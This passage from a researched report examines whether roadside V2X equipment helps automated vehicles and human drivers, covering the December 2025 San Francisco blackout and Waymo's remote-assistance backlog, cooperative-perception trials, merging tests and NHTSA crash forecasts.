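Such a rate is also hard to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that a sensor misses fewer than one pedestrian in 36,500, testers would need about 110,000 pedestrian appearances without a miss. The city would learn very little from one site. If 2,000 cars a day passed one van, a dangerous moment would occur there about every 50 days. Even the inadequate 99 percent sensor would cause a collision only about once in 14 years, so the city might believe for a decade that it worked perfectly.

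Mobileye reduces this burden by using two independent systems. It estimates that testers need only tens of thousands of hours of data to validate each one. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were unrelated, they would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But none of the car's sensors can detect what is behind the van, so they can't back up the roadside sensor there. A city could install both a camera and a radar on the pole. If each independently missed one pedestrian in 200, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 40,000 cases. That figure would not hold if a second van blocked both sensors, because their failures would no longer be independent.

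The car would also need a plan for losing the message. To slow gently from 50 to 37 km/h before it comes within 12 metres of the danger point, it has to start reacting about 38 metres away. If the last "empty" message expires before then, the car can return to its cautious speed. If it expires later, the car has to brake harder, and inside 20 metres it has no choice but to rely on the sensor being right.

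### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Under California law, drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns.

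In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator for robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm that day. Their software treats dark signals as four-way stops. In some cases, the car first requests confirmation from a remote assistance worker that it can safely proceed, and it waits at the intersection for an answer.

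This worked for the first few hours. Waymo detected some dark signals as early as noon without notable problems. At about 3 pm it began returning cars to their depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above normal and the answers came more slowly, so some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

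A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, almost no car waits long. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to join waits five minutes. Each waiting car may block others, including other Waymos. These figures are hypothetical, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote workers in March 2026 for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

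The regulator counts any stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area during the eleven hours. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED used a similar figure, but both mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles. The same day, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

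The failures still disrupted emergency services. The SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the PG&E substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm, nine minutes before the suspension, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck from reaching a burning building. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Since July 2026, state law has required operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

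Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, compares the confirmation requests to a debugging feature that Waymo had left in its software without enough people to support it. The two diagnoses are compatible. The cars mostly recognised what was in front of them, but Waymo had made some of their decisions depend on a limited number of people, who could not keep up when requests surged that evening.

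Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, and cars there receive this information and send fewer confirmation requests.

### Would roadside units have helped?

A roadside unit usually draws its power from the same supply as the signal. Without a battery, it would have stopped transmitting when the power failed, and the cars would have received no information from the unit or the signal.

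Some cities install backup batteries at traffic signals. The City of Boston (2023) specifies systems that can supply 1,500 watts for at least 2.5 hours. In California, Santa Rosa chose batteries that run signals and detectors for over four hours, according to SFBay, and the City of San Rafael tried batteries that last up to 12 hours, or 24 if the signal only flashes red. Texas does not require backup power at signals, according to TxDOT's *Uninterruptible Power Supply/Battery Back-up (UPS/BBU) System*. In San Francisco, a signal that lost power at noon would have gone dark by 2:30 pm with Boston's minimum battery and soon after 4 pm with Santa Rosa's, both before Waymo's backlog began. San Rafael's battery could have lasted until midnight. Many signals lost power later in the day, so even the smaller batteries would have kept some of them running through the worst hour.

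But a battery that keeps the signal lit solves the problem for every driver, without a radio. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) used generators to restore several signals, as its *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025) recounts. Audacy's *Energy back up plan underway in Santa Rosa* reports a federal grant of $1.4 million for 170 intersections there, or about $8,200 each. At that price, batteries for the more than 1,300 signalised intersections that the SFMTA maintains would cost about $11 million.

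A roadside radio could help during a power cut if it kept running after the traffic lights went out. If the roadside unit and its computer used 50 watts, the battery Boston specifies could run them for 75 hours if it powered nothing else. The unit could then broadcast a signed message that the signal was dark. This might have prevented some confirmation requests, if the car could not tell whether the signal had failed or its camera had missed the light. The message would not have shown whether other drivers would take turns. In San Rafael, many drivers ignored the all-way stop rule during earlier power cuts.

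Waymo's regional blackout marker now provides much the same information over its existing connection to the cars, without any city having to install equipment. The case for a roadside radio is stronger in a disaster that also disables the mobile network. Brooks suggests that the next large earthquake could do this and leave remote workers unable to reach the cars. A battery-powered roadside unit could still reach cars within a few hundred metres if its pole survived the earthquake.

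The city's request involved no roadside equipment either. Its emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices about emergency scenes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative would not commit to this but agreed to discuss it. Such a notice is a message from a road authority to an automated car, and it could have kept some cars away from the fires even if every signal in the city had been dark.

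### Requiring help and using it

Much of the dispute disappears once the question of whether automated vehicles need V2X is separated from whether they can benefit from it. Abuelsamid wants every automated vehicle to have V2X, but he also thinks a car must ultimately be able to drive safely using only its own sensors. The participants in ITS America's discussions who saw no need for special infrastructure generally agreed that V2X could still help. Both positions allow a car to use V2X messages to drive better, as long as it remains safe when none arrive.

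Templeton also worries that once road equipment makes cars safer, people will insist that cars are not safe enough without it. Cars would then have to stay on equipped roads, and he thinks they would lose almost all of their usefulness and fail to save most of the lives they otherwise could. This risk is real for cars that people buy and take anywhere, but much smaller for a shuttle that runs along the same 5 km every day. The shuttle's operator can check every roadside unit on the route, and if one fails, the shuttle can slow down or wait for repairs. Requiring help from the road may be reasonable for such a service.

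Companies can also become dependent without choosing to. Jack Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technology, discussed developers' hidden dependence on infrastructure in an interview with the Wilson Center. Some developers admit that traffic signals that transmit their state would be convenient. Waymo's confirmation requests show how a company can come to depend on a convenience. Waymo introduced them as an extra precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked during smaller power cuts. By December 2025, hundreds of cars were relying on them in the same part of one city.

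Automated cars could come to depend on roadside messages if engineers tuned them to expect those messages. A developer can test for this by switching the messages off and comparing how the cars drive. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports Koopman's suggestion that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A useful drill would cut the traffic signals, roadside units and mobile connection for many cars at once, because a fault that delays one car by two minutes can block a street when it affects fifty cars at the same time.

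## What have trials of automated vehicles with roadside help measured?

The most direct way to measure the value of roadside help is to run the same automated car with and without it. Few researchers have done this on real roads. Most have measured how well software detects other road users in recordings, and some have tested driving software in simulators. Road trials are rarer, although a large one took place as early as 1997.

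### Magnets under Interstate 15

In 1991, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, according to The Drive's *Early Driverless Cars Used Underground Magnets to Test in California*. The National Automated Highway System Consortium showed its results to the public in San Diego on 7–10 August 1997. The demonstration used the carpool lanes of Interstate 15, on a section 7.6 miles (12 km) long according to Roads & Bridges' *Nation's first automated highway system demonstrated in San Diego*.

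PATH, a research programme of the University of California, the state and private companies, supplied eight Buick LeSabres that steered by magnets buried along the middle of the lane. California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* gives the spacing as 4 feet (1.2 metres), or about 10,000 magnets per lane. Sensors under the bumpers measured the magnetic field, and a computer calculated the car's distance from the middle of the lane and steered. The pattern of north and south poles also encoded upcoming curves, exits and distances along the road. The cars stayed within 3 inches (7.6 cm) of the middle of the lane, and PATH reports that the system works equally well in rain, snow and poor visibility. The consortium's programme manager told *Government Technology* that cameras were not yet as reliable as magnetic markers.

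The cars drove 6.5 metres apart at up to full highway speed and kept this distance to within 10 cm while cruising. Each car measured the gap with radar and received the speed and acceleration of other cars by radio, so this half of the demonstration was V2V and did not use the magnets.

PATH calculated that such groups could more than double the capacity of a lane. Eight cars about 5 metres long, with seven gaps of 6.5 metres and 60 metres of clear road behind them, occupy about 146 metres. At 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second), one group would pass every five seconds, or about 5,700 cars an hour. PATH subtracted a quarter to allow for cars joining and leaving, which left about 4,300, compared with 2,000 with human drivers. The demonstration did not test this figure, because it used only one group of eight cars, on lanes with no ramps along the way where other traffic could merge.

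The federal government withdrew its support soon after the demonstration and turned to driver assistance, which carmakers could sell without waiting for new lanes. An automated highway would also have given the states a new maintenance job. *Design and Development of an Infrastructure Diagnostic Vehicle for AHS* describes a vehicle for finding faults in the magnets and roadside radios, and says state transport departments would probably do the checking. The magnets worked, but like RCA's cable they were useful only on roads where they had been installed and only to cars that could sense them.

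### Combining two views of an intersection

Magnets help a car find its position in the lane but provide no information about other road users. Most research on roadside help has since turned to cooperative perception.

Suppose a lidar on a signal pole detects a cyclist. The roadside computer records the cyclist's position and the time of the measurement. The car converts the position into its own coordinates, which requires knowing exactly where it is and which way it is facing. If its heading is wrong by one degree, a cyclist 50 metres away will appear about 0.9 metres from their true position. The car also has to allow for the message's age. If the measurement is 0.2 seconds old and the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second, the car should move the cyclist's recorded position forward by a metre. It then compares the result with its own detections. If it has already detected a cyclist at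 nearly the same place, it merges the two. Otherwise it adds a new one, so poor alignment can cause it to record the same cyclist twice.

In this example, the roadside unit sends a finished list of objects. It could instead send the raw lidar points, which the car would combine with its own before detecting objects. A compromise is to send features, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes from the raw data when detecting objects.

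Researchers usually score object detection by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. AP is high when the software finds most of the labelled objects with few false detections. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by a set share, often half.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022) released DAIR-V2X, the first large set of real recordings from vehicle and roadside sensors together. They drove an equipped car through 28 intersections in Beijing and chose 100 scenes of 20 seconds each. For the comparison below, they used 9,311 pairs of nearly simultaneous lidar frames, one from the car and one from roadside sensors.

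| Data the software used | AP, all distances | AP, 50–100 m | Data sent per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's lidar only | 31.3 | 12.6 | None |
| Car's lidar and roadside object list | 41.9 | 18.8 | 336 bytes |
| Car's lidar and raw roadside lidar data | 50.0 | 33.1 | 1.38 million bytes |

The object list raised the score by about 11 points and the raw data by about 19. Raw data helped most beyond 50 metres, where the car's lidar detected little. But the roadside lidar had 300 beams and the car's only 40, so part of the gain came from the roadside sensor being better. A car with a better lidar might gain less.

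### Fitting the data through a real radio

At ten frames a second, sending the raw data in *DAIR-V2X* would require about 110 megabits per second, while sending the object list would require about 0.03. Most studies of cooperative perception assume that all data arrives instantly. *CooperScene* tested this assumption with three cars and one roadside lidar, all with commercial C-V2X radios, in 24 scenes at intersections, highway ramps and car parks. It measured how long the radios would take to deliver the data and scored the software with and without those delays.

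The table gives its results for one car and the roadside lidar. V2VNet and V2X-ViT are established methods that share features. CoSDH, a newer method, selects only the regions where the other side needs more information and combines features with finished detections.

| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | AP, unlimited network | AP, real C-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 10 MB | 64 s | 42 | 33 |
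| V2X-ViT | 0.34 MB | 2.2 s | 41 | 38 |
| CoSDH | 0.06 MB | 0.3 s | 44 | 43 |

The radios achieved about 1.6 megabits per second with CoSDH. At that speed, one raw frame from *DAIR-V2X* would take about seven seconds to arrive, and a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 100 metres in that time.

Much of the three methods' advantage over cars working alone probably comes from their software rather than the roadside data. The cars scored 18 to 24 alone, while V2VNet scored 33 with roadside data that was more than a minute old. Data that old can hardly show where anything is now, apart from parked cars. A fair test would run each method with the roadside data switched off.

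Sharing data with more partners could even lower the score. With two other cars and the roadside lidar sharing data, V2VNet scored 75 on an unlimited network but 23 over the real radios, about the same as a car alone. CoSDH scored 61 with two other cars, with or without the roadside lidar. In another version of the test, the radio had room for all the data, but lost packets and delay still lowered the score.

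### How large is the gain?

*How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) examines how much such results depend on the way researchers measure them. On the DAIR-V2X recordings, adding one roadside viewpoint raised the score for detecting cars from 68.5 to 75.6. In published results on V2X-Real, a set of recordings with several cars and roadside units, the score rose from 21.2 to 35.8 when all of them shared data. The V2X-Real scores cannot be compared with the DAIR-V2X scores because the studies used different object classes, distances and test scenes.

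Zhao and colleagues' first analysis of V2X-Real had found a gain of only 1.6 points. They had put all road users into a single class and left out distant ones. Cars dominated that class, but a second viewpoint probably helps most with pedestrians and trucks, which were harder for the software to detect. They had also trained their first model on less data, so the change in scoring does not explain the whole difference.

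Roadside equipment may also help more when no other connected car is nearby, which would matter most to the first buyers of onboard units. In one comparison it seemed to help about seventeen times as much, but the frames without other connected cars came from different scenes, with objects further away. The ratio fell to 3.3 on a broader set of scenes and to 1.7 within the only scene that contained both situations. The last figure is based on fewer than 80 frames of each kind.

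Coverage limits the benefit too. In one part of V2X-Real, 43 percent of frames had a roadside unit within 70 metres, and 27 percent had no partner of any kind. If a roadside unit adds ten points where it is in range and nothing elsewhere, the average gain at 43 percent coverage is 4.3 points.

Object lists are the easiest data to send, but their benefit is uncertain. In *V2X-DGPE* (2025), merging the object lists from *DAIR-V2X* scored 63.7, slightly worse than the 65.2 for the car's lidar alone, when a detection had to overlap the true box by at least 50 percent. When the required overlap was 70 percent, the gap grew to 9 points. This suggests that the roadside unit often found the right objects but that their boxes were slightly misplaced after the merge. Such an error matters less for a pedestrian the car cannot see than for a car it already sees well.

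### Late and misplaced detections

Yu and colleagues simulated delay by replacing each roadside frame with an earlier one. With object lists, the score fell from 41.9 to 40.2 when the roadside data was one frame old (about a tenth of a second) and to 35.3 when it was two frames old, which erased more than half of the original 10.6-point gain. They then used two successive roadside frames to estimate each object's speed and project its position forward to the present, but this recovered only 1.4 of the 6.6 points lost at two frames.

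In *Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection via Feature Flow Prediction* (2023), the roadside computer sends features along with an estimate of how they are changing, so the car can update them to the moment it needs. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, this method scored over two points higher than sharing raw data and sent at most a tenth as much data. A tenth of a raw frame is still about 140,000 bytes, which the *CooperScene* radios would need around 0.7 seconds to deliver.

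Position errors have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues added random errors to the vehicles' positions in simulated recordings. As the typical error grew to one metre, the score fell from 91 to 82, even though the software had trained with such errors. The roadside unit's own position had no error in the simulation, so real results could be worse. Satellite errors as large as those in Modena would be a bigger problem. *UrbanV2X* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings from Hong Kong for work on this problem. The roadside equipment includes lidar, a satellite receiver and ultra-wideband radio, which can measure distances to a vehicle.

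### From better detection to better driving

A higher detection score helps passengers only if it changes how the car drives. Some researchers therefore have software plan a path through recorded traffic and count how often that path would have hit something. *OmniV2X* (2026) reports collisions in 0.06 percent of cases on average, or 0.01 percent when the car also received the lane map in a standard MAP message. *V2X-WAM* (2026) reports 0.01 percent, compared with 0.12 percent for an earlier cooperative method. It sends about 98,000 bytes (0.8 megabits) a second, which could be within the capacity of the *CooperScene* radios.

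These percentages are weak evidence about safety on the road. Road users in a recording cannot react to the planned path, and a poor decision does not change the next frame, which still shows what happened after the original driver's decision. The methods behind the 0.12 and 0.01 percent figures both use roadside data, so comparing them does not measure what that data contributes.

Simulators avoid the first problem because the software's decisions change what happens next. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated car on 85 simulated routes with and without roadside detections. The detections raised the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, from 62.9 to 70.7. They also reduced the number of routes on which the car got stuck or ran out of time from 28 to 18. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain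 in driving score runs from 0.3 to 15.5 points, so the true gain could be very small.

In earlier cooperative systems, the planner received the shared data directly and had to learn from recorded driving when to react to it. Li and colleagues examined 7,158 cases in which the expert driver in the training data braked for something. The car's own sensors could detect the cause in 97.7 percent of them, and the cause was never a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could see. Training on such data therefore does almost nothing to teach a planner to use the roadside unit's data.

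Their system does not change the planner, which generates several paths and speeds using only the car's own sensors. A separate program predicts where every detected road user will go, including those detected only by the roadside unit. If the planner's top-ranked option is too risky, the system picks the most similar safe alternative, usually the same path at a lower speed.

Li and colleagues also staged 72 dangerous situations and removed all pedestrians from the car's own sensor data. The car collided in 51 of them without roadside detections and in 19 with them. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a roadside sensor can make up for what the car cannot see, but the researchers designed the test to make the car as dependent on the sensor as possible. On the ordinary routes, a roadside unit sometimes revealed a danger before the car detected it, typically 1.4 seconds earlier.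 At 50 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in that time, nearly the whole stopping distance in the example of the parked van.

The simulation also made roadside help easier to use than it would be in a city, because it placed a roadside unit 12 metres ahead of the car and delivered every message on time and intact. Sharing data did not make up for a weak planner. One system that used no shared data scored 66.7, more than any of the older cooperative systems in the comparison, although it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 routes.

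*VAST* (2026) reports a mixed result for Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. In 50 simulated runs, the car collided 39 times without V2X information and 20 times with it. Near misses rose from 7 to 28, so the number of runs with neither a collision nor a near miss fell from 4 to 2. In several runs, the car slowed for a distant vehicle it had learned of through V2X, then collided with a closer vehicle that failed to yield and drove into its path. Early information can therefore make a car slow down in the wrong place, which detection scores don't measure.

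### Merging on a test track

Roadside sensors are clearly useful at motorway merges, where a merging vehicle has to find a gap in traffic that a barrier or slope may hide until it reaches the acceleration lane. A loaded truck has to choose its gap especially early because it accelerates slowly. At 0.5 m/s², it needs 11 seconds and about 216 metres to go from 60 to 80 km/h. A car in the main lane at 100 km/h covers 309 metres in that time, so a car that ends up beside the truck starts about 93 metres behind it.

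Japan's National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management (NILIM) compared merges with and without roadside help on its test track in March 2022. Roadside sensors tracked five vehicles in the main lane, and an antenna sent their positions and speeds to the merging car over a 120-metre stretch before the acceleration lane. The institute was developing the system for automated driving, but in this test a person drove, with a screen showing the main-lane vehicles and the longest gap between them.

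NILIM's *Release of effect verification of "Merging Support Information Provision System" by FOT* (2022) reports the following results.

| Acceleration lane | Successful merges without help | Successful merges with help |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 65 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| 200 m | 72 of 74 | 98 of 99 |

If roadside help had made no difference on the short lane, the chance of all ten failures falling in the runs without it would have been about 1 in 1,400. That calculation treats the runs as independent, so it overstates the evidence if the same few drivers made many of them. All ten failures happened with faster traffic in the main lane, seven in 15 attempts at 90 km/h and three in 30 attempts at 70 km/h.

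On the 200-metre lane, the system made almost no difference because drivers already had enough room to look for a gap and adjust their speed. It is therefore most useful where a road authority has short ramps and no space to lengthen them. With or without the system, main-lane drivers rarely had to avoid the merging car, doing so in three of 330 recorded cases. NILIM's result suggests what an automated vehicle could do with the same information, but the vehicle's software might choose gaps better or worse than these drivers did.

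### A hidden junction in Ulm

The German project MEC-View tested an automated car in real traffic at a junction in Lehr, a district of Ulm. A house close to the road hides the traffic that the car must give way to. The project mounted cameras and lidars on streetlights, and a nearby server combined their detections, predicted where each road user was going and sent the result to the car over a mobile network.

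Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors*, give a delay of about 10 to 20 milliseconds for this network, which the project had tuned for the purpose. The sensors covered about 85 metres of road from the junction. This gave the car ten seconds' notice of a vehicle approaching at the 30 km/h speed limit, and would give about six seconds' notice of one doing 50 km/h. The software could also add an imaginary vehicle approaching at the speed limit from just beyond the sensors' range, in case a real one was there.

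The car did not take the roadside data on trust. It compared the roadside object list with its own in the area that both covered and estimated how likely the roadside data was to be reliable. If this probability is r, and q is the chance that a planned merge becomes unsafe when the data is reliable, the planner calculates the total risk as

(1 − r) + r × q

If r is 99 percent and q is 0.5 percent, the total risk is about 1.5 percent, and two-thirds of it comes from doubt about the data. More reliable roadside equipment would then help more than better traffic predictions. If the two lists clearly disagreed, the car used only its own sensors. But agreement in the shared area is only indirect evidence about the hidden road, because a roadside camera could work well in one direction and have a dirty lens in the other.

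According to the project's announcement, republished as Advanced Manufacturing Madrid's *How cars and infrastructure work together in automated city driving*, the car can use gaps in traffic to merge without stopping. This shows that an automated car can act on roadside detections at a public junction, but not how much time the sensors save. To measure that, the project would need to send the same car through the junction many times with the sensors off and compare waiting times, hard braking and gaps to other vehicles. Results from one junction would also be a weak guide to the benefit elsewhere, since the house, the low speed limit and the specially tuned network all favour roadside sensors.

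### Trucks on the Shin-Tomei Expressway

Japan has the most ambitious road trial, on the Shin-Tomei Expressway southwest of Tokyo. ASCE's *Dedicated self-driving truck lane to open in Japan* (2024) describes a planned lane of roughly 100 km, with roadside sensors to help self-driving trucks merge and to detect objects that have fallen onto the road. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries delivers Merging Support Information System for autonomous trucks* reports that the manufacturer of some of the equipment tested it in June 2024 on a section that had not yet opened to traffic. In March 2025, James's *MHI-MS develops Merging Support Information System for MLIT autonomous truck trial* reported that the company had since joined the government's truck trial on the open expressway.

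Besides merging information, the roadside systems provide notice of obstacles beyond the range of a truck's sensors, recommended speeds and data that helps trucks drive in close groups, according to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Autonomous trucking shifts into gear in Japan*. Early notice of an obstacle may help a truck that needs a long distance to stop as much as merging information does.

In February 2026, the software company TIER IV and two partners carried customers' freight between Tokyo and Osaka in an automated semi-trailer truck. Logistics Manager's *Autonomous trucking trial completed in Japan* reports that the truck made two round trips on a route of about 500 km, with automated driving for around 100 km on the Shin-Tomei Expressway. The truck had "Level 2+" technology, so a driver had to supervise it.

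Even if the truck drove itself for 100 km on each of the four one-way trips, the total would be only 400 km. If a driver had to intervene once every 1,000 km on average, a trial of that length would have about a 67 percent chance (e^−0.4) of having no interventions. Such a trial can test whether the truck, the road equipment and the freight schedule work together, but it is too short to determine whether roadside information makes the truck safer.

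No comparison of automated trucks merging there with and without the information seems to have been published yet. Such a comparison could be fairly small if it used ramps with short merging lanes. On NILIM's short lane, 75 merges with the information and 75 without were enough to show a difference, while its long lane would have required thousands. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports plans for a merging test with carmakers on Tokyo's Metropolitan Expressway, which may provide such a comparison.

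### How large would a crash study have to be?

No published study appears to compare the crash rates of driverless fleets with and without roadside messages. The US government was still looking for prototypes in September 2026, when USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* announced up to $5 million for carmakers' vehicles that combine automation with communication. UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* (2026) describes a new $5.7 million project to predict collisions at intersections with roadside sensors. The project aims to reduce these collisions by 10 to 25 percent, mainly by warning people and adjusting signals. This target provides a useful range for estimating how much driving a fleet study would need.

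Suppose a driverless fleet has one injury crash per million kilometres, and half of its cars receive roadside messages. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent reduction in crashes at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study would need about 220 crashes among the cars without messages and 165 among those with them. The fleet would have to drive about 440 million kilometres to produce that many. Detecting a 10 percent reduction would take about 3 billion kilometres.

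If each of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars drove 80,000 km a year, the fleet would cover 240 million km a year. At that rate, detecting a 25 percent reduction would take a little under two years, and detecting a 10 percent reduction would take about twelve.

Roadside messages cannot prevent most kinds of crash. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, 19 of the car's 31 collisions with other road users happened when someone hit it from behind or while it was stationary. If one injury crash in twenty involves a hidden road user, and messages prevent a quarter of those, the total falls by just over 1 percent. A study could count only crashes involving hidden road users, but these would occur once every 20 million kilometres, so it would still need almost 9 billion kilometres of driving. Waymo's fleet would take about 37 years to drive that far, and would need roadside units everywhere it went.

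Hard braking is easier to study because it is more common than crashes. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 km, a study could detect a 10 percent reduction after about 3 million km, which 100 cars could drive in four and a half months. The operator could turn the messages on or off at random each day at the same intersections, so that weather and traffic would be similar with and without them. It would also have to record near misses, waiting times and interventions, because less hard braking does not always mean safer driving. A car may brake hard to avoid hitting a child who was hidden behind a van, or fail to brake because it did not detect the child.

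## Do roadside messages prevent crashes when people drive?

American roads carry roughly 250 million light vehicles, while Waymo has about 3,000 driverless cars. For the next few years, nearly every vehicle that passes a roadside unit will have a human driver, so benefits to those drivers must justify most of the early cost. If warnings prevent many crashes now, a city can install roadside units for current drivers and let automated cars use them later. Otherwise, the city needs another reason to install them, such as faster buses, or has to spend the money in the hope that automated cars become common.

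Most of the large estimates of the safety benefit are forecasts that combine past crash records with assumptions about how well a warning works. Field trials have measured how accurate the warnings are and how drivers respond to them. Comparing crash counts with and without messages would give the best evidence, but crashes are so rare that this would take far more cars than the trials had.

### The forecast of 439,000 to 615,000 crashes

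The best-known American forecast is the *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. It estimated that two vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) functions could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year. The analysis supported a proposed rule to put radios in all new light vehicles, but the government withdrew the proposal in 2023.

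One function, intersection movement assist, warns a driver at an intersection that another vehicle is approaching from the side. The other, left turn assist, warns a driver about to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. NHTSA chose these two because it had enough data on them and thought only V2V could provide them effectively. It also estimated that a V2V warning could prevent 36 to 54 percent of collisions with a stopped vehicle ahead, but it left this benefit out because it could not tell how much the radio would add to a radar-based warning.

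NHTSA's proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), counts about 771,000 crashes a year that intersection movement assist might address and 299,000 that left turn assist might. The warnings would have to work in about 41 to 57 percent of these 1.07 million crashes to prevent 439,000 to 615,000 of them.

NHTSA estimated this effectiveness using a computer model of crash situations and tests in a driving simulator. It had no data from real crashes, since no cars with the functions were on sale. Volunteers in a simulator may respond better than ordinary drivers, because they probably expect something to happen and have not had months of false alarms.

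The forecast is also for a distant year, when practically every light vehicle would have a radio and both warnings. NHTSA assumed that the rule would cover half of new vehicles in 2021 and all of them from 2023, and that carmakers would voluntarily add the warnings by 2028.

| Year | Light vehicles with radios | Crashes prevented that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 10,000–14,000 |
| 2030 | 56% | 107,000–148,000 |
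| 2040 | 91% | 350,000–488,000 |
| 2060 | 100% | 439,000–615,000 |

In 2025, more than a quarter of vehicles would have had radios, but the benefit would have been only about 2 percent of the final figure. This is because few of those vehicles would have had the warnings yet, and vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication also needs a radio in the other vehicle. If 10 percent of vehicles have radios and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles have one in 1 percent of encounters.

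None of these prevented crashes depends on a roadside message, so the forecast only weakly supports buying roadside units. A roadside unit with sensors could give a similar warning to an equipped car, even if the other car had no radio. That benefit would depend on how many intersections had such equipment and how well it worked, which NHTSA did not estimate.

Later versions of the forecast have made it sound larger. NHTSA gave the prevented crashes as 13 to 18 percent of those between light vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2024 plan repeats these percentages as a share of all reported crashes, of which there were about 5.5 million a year, but the correct share is 8 to 11 percent. The lives saved would be 3 to 4 percent of annual road deaths at the time.

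NHTSA valued the rule's full benefits at $55 to $74 billion a year, against annual costs of about $4 to $5 billion. Even if the benefits were only a tenth of that estimate, they would still have roughly covered the costs once nearly every car had a radio. The early years are harder to justify because the costs begin before the benefits.

### Where "80 percent of crashes" comes from

When USDOT announced the proposed rule, it said that V2V and V2I together could prevent up to 80 percent of crashes involving unimpaired drivers, or make them less severe. The figure seems to come from Najm, Koopmann and colleagues (2010), in *Frequency of Target Crashes for IntelliDrive Safety Systems*. They sorted police-reported crashes from 2005–2008 by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand, then decided which systems might be relevant to each type. They estimated, as an upper limit, that V2V and V2I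 together could "potentially address" 81 percent of crashes in which no driver was drunk or drowsy.

Most of that 81 percent comes from V2V. Of all reported crashes, including those with impaired drivers, V2V could address 74 percent, V2I 25 percent and the two together 75 percent. Onboard sensors could address 60 percent without any radio link. These shares overlap heavily because several systems might help in the same crash.

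A crash counts as one that a system might address if the system could send a relevant message, even if the message might not change the outcome. The V2I total includes a crash caused by a driver who saw a red light and tried to beat it. In a separate analysis of V2I, USDOT explains that its count of "targeted crashes" assumes 100 percent effectiveness and deployment.

Najm and colleagues' total for V2I is 1,465,000 crashes a year. Suppose that 20 percent of cars have onboard units, that 30 percent of these crashes happen where there is a roadside unit, and that a warning prevents half of the crashes it could address. The number prevented is then

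1,465,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 44,000

This is about 0.7 percent of all reported crashes, which would be a worthwhile reduction but is about a hundredth of what the 80 percent figure suggests. More spending can raise the first two percentages, but only trials with real drivers can show whether "half" is realistic.

### False alarms in Ann Arbor

The largest early trial was the Safety Pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which began in August 2012. About 2,800 cars, trucks and buses carried DSRC radios on ordinary roads. USDOT's *Safety Pilot (2010 – 2014)* puts the test area at more than 73 lane-miles (117 lane-km). Most of the vehicles could not warn their drivers. A USDOT presentation lists 2,362 devices that only announced a vehicle's presence to others, and 26 roadside units.

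Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, studied drivers who received warnings. They worked for a federal research centre that had not developed the technology. In their sample, 127 people drove cars with built-in systems for about six months each, and 293 had add-on devices in their own cars for a year. The evaluators used video from the built-in systems to check which vehicle had triggered each alert.

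| Warning in cars with built-in systems | False alerts |
|---|---|
| Slow or stopped vehicle ahead | About two-thirds |
| Vehicle crossing at an intersection, first six months | 61% |
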